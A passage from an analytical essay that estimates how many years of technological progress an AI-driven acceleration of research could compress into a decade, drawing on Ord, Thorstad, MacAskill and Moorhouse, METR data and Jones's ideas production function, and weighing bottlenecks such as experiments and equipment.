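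A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Generations lasting a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on all fit into two years, and A becomes infinite as long as the gains add up without limit. But if the generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, so no singularity occurs, however large the gains. The size of each gain therefore matters much less than how fast the generations shorten.

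Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. AI can revise the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but these are only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the light-based process used to print the most advanced chips could take decades.

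If generation time has a minimum and each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generations shorten and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at the faster pace of AI research. Finally, capability levels off near some ceiling.

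The argument about technological maturity depends very little on a singularity. With three-month generations, the stepwise example reaches 10^13 in a year and a half, which would be all the software improvement that Davidson and colleagues estimate is possible. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of AI progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

The height of the ceiling matters more. The highest one Ord lists is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict some chaotic systems. The next is the limit of resources, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Below that, AI might reach the best possible performance of silicon chips or neural networks without discovering better kinds of hardware or algorithms. It might also lack training data on skills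 that people never put into words. A flaw in the AI that began the process might stall progress before it reached any of these limits.

An intelligence explosion that stopped at one of the lower limits on AI capability might leave civilization well short of technological maturity. AI limited by its data could be excellent at mathematics and programming but mediocre at work that depends on a technician's unwritten know-how. Some fields would then advance much faster while others continued at nearly their old pace.

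Ord also warns that measurements over a limited range can't show whether growth will become infinite, because high returns later can make up for low returns earlier, and vice versa. The estimate of 1.2 has the same limitation, since it is based on AI software progress so far, and returns could be quite different after another millionfold improvement.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim with very little evidence behind it.

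The philosopher David Chalmers argues that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines, and gives the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over other people led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of a field, when discoveries are easiest, can't show that the pattern lasts. Ord's point about limited measurements supports this reply.

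Thorstad relies heavily on the fishing-out effect. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind it grew about eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

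The chip example supports the view that the loop would accelerate. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research increased eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced about five doublings of output, and Davidson and colleagues give the same figure for computation per dollar. Ideas did become harder to find, but returns this high would still be enough. Some of the gains came from spending on equipment, so the returns to thinking alone must be lower, but they would have to be less than a fifth as large to fall below the threshold for acceleration.

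Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest did not change, the whole process would run only ten times faster. Ord's minimum generation time is a bottleneck of this kind. It makes endless acceleration very implausible, but a tenfold speedup would still be transformative. Thorstad also points to physical limits, noting that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Most of the six orders of magnitude estimated for chip technology do depend on finding a different way to build chips.

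Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computation behind it. Exponentially more computation has improved the ratings of chess programs only linearly. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a program's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Progress toward technological maturity depends on how much research AI can do. A million copies of a good AI researcher could do far more research than one, even if no copy were smarter than the original.

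*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), agrees with Thorstad that sustained growth toward a singularity is a strong assumption. It expects growth to follow an S-shaped curve, as is typical in finite systems, but says that nobody knows where the curve will flatten. Thorstad's case against unlimited growth in intelligence is convincing, but it is much weaker against the claim that AI could multiply the amount of research by many orders of magnitude before growth slows.

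### Research effort after parity with humans

MacAskill and Moorhouse make that more modest claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They measure the total research done by humans and AI in human-researcher equivalents. They ask how much this *research effort* would grow in the decade after AI reaches parity with humanity, meaning that all AI systems together contribute as much research as all human researchers.

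In their conservative scenario, parity arrives just as a shortage of power stops training runs from getting bigger, and the software loop never takes off. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the computation available for running AI doubles. Research effort therefore grows 5-fold a year, or about 10^7-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, parity comes early and the software loop takes off. Each year, training computation doubles, algorithms become 5 times more efficient, and the computation for running AI grows 2.5-fold. Research effort therefore grows 25-fold a year, or about 10^14-fold in a decade.

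There are roughly ten million human researchers, so even the conservative scenario ends with the equivalent of 10^14 researchers, more than 10,000 for every person alive. Over the same decade, the human research workforce would grow by about half.

These totals count better algorithms as additional researchers of the same quality. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this probably understates the growth, since developers could choose to run fewer but smarter systems. But it may overstate how useful the last trillion researchers would be. How much technology they could produce is a separate question.

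Their starting point was that AI research effort was on course to grow at least 25-fold a year, with a 2.5-fold increase from more computation for running AI multiplied by a 10-fold increase from running it more efficiently. They based the 10-fold figure mostly on falling prices. In late 2022, a million tokens (word fragments) from GPT-3.5 cost $20, and by early 2025 the same number from a better model cost about $0.04.

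More recent figures reported by Genewein and colleagues suggest caution about the 10-fold figure. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, but part of that comes from cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Algorithms for running AI improve 3-fold a year by a conservative estimate, and estimates for training are as high as 6-fold. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before. Multiplying the gains from algorithms, spending and hardware gives combined growth of 11- to 23-fold a year. That is well above the conservative scenario but slightly below the aggressive one, and it could fall if investment slows.

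### Evidence from 2026

There is now some direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that it was progressing about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

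The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labor it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments matter about as much as researchers' labor, labor would have to grow by the square of that speedup, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10-fold.

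If that is right, a great deal of extra labor has produced a fairly modest acceleration. A single doubling of speed also fits several of Ord's curves. It could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, or a lasting speed-up that never compounds. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see whether another doubling follows, and how soon.

The best-known measure of AI's progress toward doing research by itself is METR's *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time skilled humans need for tasks that AI succeeds at 50% of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated this trend and expected AI to handle many month-long tasks within three to six years.

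Progress has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year instead of threefold.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human times are especially uncertain for long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

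Results inside AI companies look less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI and Google figures on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and success is often harder to define.

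METR's update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for both research-effort scenarios, which begin only once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, including choosing which problems to work on.

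Ord warns that even an infinite time horizon would not establish this. It would mean that AI could do tasks of any length, if they were like those in the benchmark, without failing. The same AI might still be unable to learn from a few examples, remember what it learned last week, or come up with an original idea.

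## How many years of progress could fit into a decade

Suppose AI comes to match human researchers, and research effort then grows ten-million-fold in a decade, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario. The stepping-on-toes and fishing-out effects would use up most of that gain, so technology would improve much less than ten-million-fold. Jones's equation gives a way to estimate how much it would improve.

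### From research to technology

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by how much each one achieves. Across the industries, products and firms they studied, the number of researchers had risen substantially while the amount each achieved had fallen sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Bloom and colleagues' estimate that the world's research effort grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at roughly the same pace. A given amount of research therefore added about a twentieth as much to growth in 2020 as in 1930.

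Jones's equation, which economists call an ideas production function, captures this if A stands for the technology of the whole economy rather than the efficiency of AI, and L for total research effort:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

Economists usually measure A by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. This rate rises with the amount of research and falls as the level of technology increases.

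MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues. λ sets the stepping-on-toes effect, so a hundred times as much research in the same year produces only about 32 times as much progress. β sets the fishing-out effect, so each doubling of technology makes the next one percent of improvement about 5.3 times as hard. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, as it has for human researchers, technology settles into growth of 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25 percent a year, which is an ordinary year of progress.

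The right λ for AI could be higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who think about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect comes from a decline in researchers' average ability, because the most able people go into research first. The millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, so λ might be closer to 1.

Steady growth of 1.25 percent is also an assumption. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) analyzes a related model in which existing knowledge can hinder further discovery. If the effect is strong enough, growth swings up and down instead of settling. An ordinary year of progress is therefore best treated as a long-run average.

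### The century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much research effort would have to grow for one decade to produce a century of progress at the ordinary pace. They illustrate such a decade by imagining the century after 1925 running ten times as fast. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts would walk on the moon in 1929.

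They calculate that effort would have to grow by a factor of 600 or more. Effort first jumps 21.5-fold, which makes progress ten times as fast because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then grows by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent, to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Ten years of 40 percent growth is a factor of about 29, and 21.5 × 29 is about 620. They estimate that without the initial jump, effort would have to double every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade.

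Both figures look too low by a factor of two or three. To offset a century of ideas getting harder to find, effort has to rise as much as it would in a century of 4 percent growth. That is a factor of 1.04^100, or about 50, rather than 29, so the total if effort jumps is nearly 1,100. If effort grows smoothly instead, the early years of the decade contribute little, and the total is about 2,700. The correction hardly affects the conclusion, because effort grows ten-million-fold even in the conservative scenario.

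Jones's equation has an exact solution for smooth growth. Moving the A terms to one side gives A^(β − 1) dA = δL^λ dt, and integrating both sides shows that A^β rises in step with all the research done so far, with L^λ as the measure of each moment's research. Suppose that effort grew at a continuous rate n0 for a long time before parity and grows at n for T years afterward. Then

(A_T/A_0)^β = 1 + (n0/n)(e^(λnT) − 1).

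The number of ordinary years of progress is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side divided by λn0. The table gives the results for a decade with n0 = 4 percent, which were calculated from the formula for this report rather than taken from a published source.

| Growth in research effort over the decade | Ordinary years if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.75 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-fold | 90 | 70 | 45 |
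| 10^7-fold (conservative) | 310 | 280 | 220 |
| 10^14-fold (aggressive) | 700 | 660 | 590 |

For the conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse report more than 300 years, against 280 here for the same λ.

β drops out because faster fishing-out slows ordinary and accelerated progress in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how many ordinary years of progress fit into the decade. MacAskill made the same point without algebra in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Anyone who pictures the technology of 2125 has already allowed for ideas getting harder to find, and the claim is only that that technology would arrive by 2035.

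The results also depend surprisingly little on the scenario. The aggressive scenario has ten million times as much growth in effort as the conservative one, but only a little over twice as much progress. At 4 percent a year, human effort would take about 400 years to grow ten-million-fold. If the same growth happened in a decade, it would produce about 310 years of progress rather than 400, because so little time would be spent at each level of effort. Each further factor of ten adds only about 55 years of progress.

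This makes the fastest proposed rates of progress hard to reach. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the decade might contain "many centuries, or even 1,000 years" of progress. The table shows many centuries, but a thousand years would take about 10^19 times as much research effort, a hundred thousand times the growth in the aggressive scenario. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with the researcher Carl Shulman discusses what thousands of years of intellectual progress in a month would look like. If technology followed the same equation, even 2,000 years in a month would require effort to grow about 10^39-fold. In the previous section's estimates, effective compute could grow only 10^32-fold with the Sun's whole output.

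A different equation would give much less progress. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a rule, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount to the speed. Returns diminish this way because AI researchers first take on the work that is easy to divide among them, until almost nothing is left that more of them could usefully do at once. After a ten-million-fold rise in effort, progress is about 13 times as fast as before, but it averages only about 7 times as fast over the decade. That gives about 70 ordinary years of progress in the conservative scenario and 130 in the aggressive one. The true figures would be lower, because this rule leaves out the fishing-out effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that under this rule the case for a century of progress in a decade is no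 longer clear.

Present evidence is not enough to choose between the two rules, because they differ most when research effort grows far more than 100-fold in a decade, and across the whole economy it has never grown even that much. But both rules imply a large acceleration, and it seems fair to say that thinking alone could fit between 50 and 700 ordinary years of progress into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply their estimate of the research effort needed by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

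### Acceleration is not arrival

All of this concerns the speed of progress, but the second premise also depends on how far away the limit of technology is, since it says that civilization could come *near* that limit. Jones's equation has no limit, so more research always increases A, however large it becomes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that diminishing returns alone never halt progress in equations of this kind, and that this is just a by-product of their simple form. Ord adds that a different equation could easily include a ceiling, but somebody would have to specify how high it is.

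The conservative scenario produces about 310 ordinary years of progress whether technological maturity is 100 ordinary years away or 100,000. If it is 100 years away, civilization reaches it well before the decade is over, and the equation then stops applying, but if it is 100,000 years away, the decade would be the most eventful in history and still leave almost everything to invent. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that the decade ends in technological maturity, and a century of progress in a decade doesn't imply that it would.

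### How far away maturity might be

Hardly anyone has tried to measure how far away technological maturity is. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Its example is Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a year or two after AI takes over research, it will probably develop things like "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machines that build objects atom by atom). Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly, but is much less sure that a shortage of excellent workers is the main thing holding such technologies back.

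The paper proposes picking one technology and defining it precisely, making explicit assumptions about the number, speed and skill of the AI workers, and then estimating how long they would take. The only public example it identifies is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robots could build. Binder finds that the system could double in size within weeks.

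Engineers have sometimes foreseen technologies long before anyone built them. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space and gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before a rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples because the predictions proved right. Such predictions are also better at showing that a technology is possible than at showing how long it will take. To estimate how far away technological maturity is, researchers would have to repeat the exercise for every important capability, including those nobody has thought of. A few dozen such studies could give them a lower bound. If one important technology turned out to be 500 years away at the ordinary pace of progress, maturity would be at least that far away.

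Another approach is to estimate how long technologies would take to reach known physical limits. At the average pace of improvement over the past three centuries, heat engines would reach the Carnot limit for today's turbine temperatures in less than 20 years. If the energy efficiency and speed of today's AI chips each doubled every two years, the chips would come close to Landauer's bound on efficiency in about 35 years and reach Lloyd's limit on computing speed for a kilogram of matter in about 230. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in a calculation quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, found that even a civilization that spread through space at the speed of light could not keep Moore's law going for more than 600 years.

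*Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, a skeptical essay, argues, among other things, that many technologies can't become orders of magnitude more efficient. This is a good reason to doubt that the economy will grow enormously, but it also supports the case for early technological maturity. If there is little room left for improvement, civilization is already fairly close to the limit in those fields, and a modest acceleration would be enough to reach it.

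In *Steps Up the Ladder*, Robin Hanson makes one of the few estimates for civilization as a whole. Hanson pictures growth as a ladder on which each step makes humanity 26 percent more capable, so ten steps make it ten times as capable. Humanity has climbed about 87 steps in two million years. Each step took foragers 50,000 years, farmers about 300, and industrial societies about five. Hanson estimates that a civilization filling the solar system with simulated human minds is about 150 steps further up, and that one filling the observable universe is another 210. At the industrial pace, humanity would reach the first in 750 years and the second in 1,800.

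Hanson's steps measure the total size of the population or economy, so they include growth that needs no invention. A society with good robots could take many of these steps by building more of what it already had. Technology may therefore be closer to maturity than these figures suggest.

The calculations based on the galaxy's atoms suggest that growth can continue at present rates for at most several thousand more years. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* cites a shorter limit based on energy use, which would exceed the combined output of all the galaxy's stars within 2,500 years if it grew at 2.3 percent a year. Hanson also says, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that we will "eventually learn everything worth knowing." These limits suggest that anyone who places technological maturity more than several thousand years away at present rates of progress needs to justify that, though they don't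 estimate how far away it actually is.

As a further check, productivity growth of 1.25 percent per ordinary year would make the economy about 12 times as productive after 200 ordinary years, about 270,000 times after 1,000, and about 10^54 times after 10,000. A limit of 12 times present productivity seems too low, given how much work people still do by hand, and a limit of 10^54 times is very hard to take seriously. If mature technology made the same labor and capital a thousand to a million times as productive, reaching it would take about 550 to 1,100 ordinary years of progress. Nobody has good evidence for that range either, but economists and engineers could at least work on the question.

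Productivity is an awkward measure for this argument, though. Epoch AI objects that economic statistics are a poor guide to when particular technologies will arrive, and the objection is especially strong here. Nuclear weapons, for example, transformed the balance of power but hardly show up in productivity figures. A civilization could be close to its maximum productivity and still lack a device that would let a small group overthrow everyone else.

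Average progress across fields can also be a misleading measure of how close a civilization is to technological maturity. A civilization is mature only when it has nearly all the important capabilities, so one important field that lags behind delays maturity, however far ahead the others are. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress in a decade doesn't require every field to speed up, since rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for none in medicine. That is right for average progress, but the distance to maturity depends on the slowest field that could still produce an upheaval.

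### Two hundred years, a thousand or ten thousand

The formula also shows how much the conclusion depends on the distance. These figures are again a fresh calculation, with λ = 1.

| Distance in ordinary years | Growth in effort needed to arrive within a decade | Time to arrive if effort grows 5-fold a year | If it grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85,000-fold | 7 years | 4 years |
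| 1,000 | 10^19-fold | 27 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 10^177-fold | out of reach | out of reach |

If technological maturity is 200 years of progress away, the argument works very well. Civilization gets there within the decade in both scenarios. When λ is 0.5, it still does, though only just in the conservative scenario. Under the harsher logarithmic rule, the conservative scenario would take about 17 years, still well within the lifetimes of most people now alive.

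If technological maturity is 1,000 years of progress away, the decade after parity isn't enough to reach it, but a few decades could be if effort kept growing at the same rate throughout. That would require 10^19-fold growth, which is less than the 10^23-fold growth in effective compute that Davidson and colleagues thought possible with energy captured on Earth. But most of their estimate depends on new kinds of chips and a vast number of factories, so better software alone would not be enough.

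If research effort instead stopped growing after the conservative decade, progress would soon slow sharply. Civilization would have made about 310 ordinary years of progress by the end of the decade, but the total would reach only about 440 after another century and 550 after another 10,000 years. Research effort would be ten million times today's, but progress would still be very slow because the problems would be much harder and the effort would no longer be growing. If technological maturity is 1,000 ordinary years away, civilization could therefore reach it by the middle of the century or never, depending on how long the growth lasts.

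Ten thousand ordinary years of progress is out of reach under any assumptions, because it would require more AI researchers than there are atoms in the galaxy. Even if research effort grew 10^32-fold and stayed at that level for a million years, civilization would make only about 2,100 ordinary years of progress. Human researchers couldn't get there either, because research effort is assumed to grow by 4 percent in an ordinary year, and nobody could keep that up for 10,000 years.

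The argument could hold even if technology is still far from its limit. According to the equation, once effort stops growing, the pace of progress falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. A century later, technology would be improving at about a quarter of today's pace, and after a thousand years at about a fortieth. To people living then, a civilization far below the limit would look very much like one that had reached it.

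The resemblance would not hold over the whole future, because with this kind of decline the total grows without limit. A government that expected to last forever could still expect about 230 more ordinary years of progress between the hundredth year and the millionth, more than twice as much as in the twentieth century.

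## What thinking alone cannot speed up

The estimates for a decade of accelerated research mostly account for thinking, but research also requires experiments, equipment, construction and permission. On January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized a vaccine design. American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18. Years of earlier research had made the quick design possible, but even an AI that produced it instantly would have shortened the eleven months from genome to authorization by only two days.

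The rest of the time went on making doses, enrolling 30,000 volunteers and waiting for enough of them to fall ill to show whether the vaccine worked. That was still much faster than the previous record for a new vaccine, which was about four years. Governments saved time by paying for factories before the trial results were known, and by letting companies overlap stages of testing that they normally complete one at a time. Some delays in research can therefore be avoided, but the trial still had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus.

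### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a project takes ten years and nothing can shorten one of them. If AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes a year, so it goes ten times faster at most. In general, if nothing can shorten a share f of the time and the rest goes s times faster, the whole project goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. When f is a tenth, speeding up the rest tenfold makes the project 5.3 times faster, a hundredfold speed-up makes it 9.2 times faster, and a millionfold speed-up makes it almost exactly 10 times faster. When f is a half, the project can never go more than twice as fast.

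Scarce equipment is a softer limit. Researchers with one good microscope can get more out of it by thinking harder about what to look at, though each extra hour of thought helps less than the last. A simple model treats research effort as the square root of the product of thinking and equipment, so a hundred times as much thinking with the same equipment counts as ten times as much research effort.

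The table applies these limits to MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, in which thinking grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. The first three rows come from Jones's equation with λ = 0.75, and the last two are ten years multiplied by the greatest possible speed-up.

| What limits research | Ordinary years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Thinking alone | 280 |
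| Thinking and equipment equally, with equipment doubling every year | 175 |
| Thinking and equipment equally, with equipment growing 4 percent a year | 105 |
| Nothing can shorten a tenth of the time | At most 100 |
| Nothing can shorten half of the time | At most 20 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment looks small. If equipment matters as much as thinking and keeps growing at 4 percent a year, ten-million-fold growth in thinking produces only about 3,900-fold growth in research. That is barely enough for the century of progress in a decade that they describe, and progress that fast would be impossible if half of the time research takes can't be shortened.

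Nobody knows the right value of f for research as a whole, and it clearly differs between fields.

### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

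Ten weeks earlier, Insilico Medicine had given the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Checking the drug will therefore take years, whereas checking the proof took about a day. A cleverer AI might have found a better drug, but patients would still have to take it for a long time before doctors could tell whether it helped.

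Mathematics isn't a fast subject by nature. Mathematicians had been stuck on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. But they were stuck because they lacked an idea, and AI can supply ideas. Medicine lacks ideas too, as well as patients, laboratories and time.

Most sciences fall somewhere in between. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work in about 33 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast. They put most of the saved time into more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

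One would expect a growing backlog if AI made ideas easier to produce but not easier to test. The extra ideas can still be useful, because a scientist with fifty hypotheses can test the best five. However, the scientists were reporting their own impressions, and a longer list could also contain more bad ideas. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

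Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They could easily be right, since faster reading and writing do help, but these can't help much once the main delay is in the laboratory.

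### How far the replies reach

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment will slow progress, but give several reasons to think the slowdown won't be severe.

One argument is that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest. But a slow field can still delay technological maturity if its discoveries could change who holds power or which values prevail. Particle physics is slow. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and recorded the first collisions in 2009. If Carroll is right that undiscovered particles hardly affect everyday matter, the argument doesn't depend on the next collider. Biology is harder to set aside, because it could produce a new plague or a drug that changes what people want.

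Another reply is that AI could design much better experiments. When experiments are scarce, it is worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on planning one and analyzing the results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an encouraging example. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team took most of a decade to work out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent. Within two days it gave five possible explanations, and the one it ranked highest matched the team's answer.

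That hint would have saved the team years at the start, but they recognized the right answer because they had already done the experiments. Without those results, they would have had five plausible explanations and a good idea of where to begin. Better planning can also speed up research only so much. If nine in ten experiments teach researchers nothing and AI always picks the useful one, a field moves ten times faster, and more thought about which experiment to run adds nothing further.

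Simulation could replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, work that would have taken millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had determined experimentally over several decades. AI could get much more out of existing data in the same way, but many fields have no comparable collection. Doctors also could not trust a simulation of the whole human body until trials with real patients had shown it to be accurate.

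Finally, spending on equipment would rise sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to run many more experiments, perhaps directed by AI scientists, until robots can take over. This would greatly ease the shortage of equipment, but running a thousand experiments at once doesn't make any of them finish sooner. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, while mice need about ten weeks to produce a new generation and humans need two or three decades. Suppose AI invented a drug to keep healthy 70-year-olds alive until 100. Doctors would need up to thirty years to confirm that it worked, unless some early sign, such as a change in the blood, reliably predicted the result. Establishing that the sign was reliable might itself take decades.

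Governments could relax the rules that slow research, as they did for the coronavirus vaccine. But officials and voters would still think at the same speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Under that pressure, governments might approve new technologies without proper scrutiny, or reject any they hadn't had time to understand.

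Together, these replies make it hard to believe that abundant thinking would barely speed up research, but they are much less convincing as a case that every important field would finish within a decade. A field that depends on watching people age could easily take until the second half of the century.

### How hard particular technologies are

Figures for research as a whole can't be used to predict when any one technology will arrive. So JS Denain and Anson Ho, who wrote the July 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter in a personal capacity, want estimates of how long a specified AI workforce would take to develop one precisely defined technology. An obvious candidate is the near-light-speed spacecraft that Cotra thinks could arrive within a year or two of AI taking over research.

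Denain and Ho suggest that researchers start with something easier to picture than a superintelligent AI, such as a billion AI systems, each as good as a top human expert. This is their answer to skeptics who might say that nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would do. If the billion expert-level systems could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they probably couldn't, people who disagree could at least argue about which further abilities would make it possible.

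Cotra's spacecraft is an easy case for a rough version of the method. Accelerating one tonne to 90 percent of the speed of light takes at least 1.2 × 10^20 joules, which is as much energy as humanity uses in two and a half months at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). A launch system that wasted nine-tenths of its energy would need about two years of the world's supply. A one-gram probe would need only a millionth as much. Building a large spacecraft of this kind in a year or two would therefore require a much bigger energy industry as well as a clever design. Nanotechnology would need far less energy, and its timing depends more on how many rounds of laboratory work it takes to find molecular machines that work.

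The best-known study of this sort is by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who examined probes that would land in another star system and build copies of themselves from local materials. According to Epoch AI's essay, they combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for taking planets apart. They concluded that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe. Their work is good evidence that known physics permits such a project, but weaker evidence about timing, because engineers would have to test machines that run unattended for centuries. Denain and Ho would like such studies to specify what AI could contribute.

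In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra also made the broader forecast that there is a pretty good chance the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers. She described this as "10,000 years of progress", but progress was very slow in most of those years. On Hanson's ladder of growth, humanity has climbed roughly 47 steps since farming began, which would take about 235 years at the industrial pace of five years a step. That is far less than 10,000 years of progress at the industrial pace, which would require more AI researchers than the galaxy has atoms. Understood this way, Cotra's forecast is ambitious but within the range that thinking alone could provide.

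### The industrial explosion

Equipment and energy would become much less scarce if robots and factories could build more robots and factories. Rapid industrial growth of this kind is called an *industrial explosion*. Today a company that doubles its machines must also find people to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. If robots did that work, the economy could build more workers as well as more machines.

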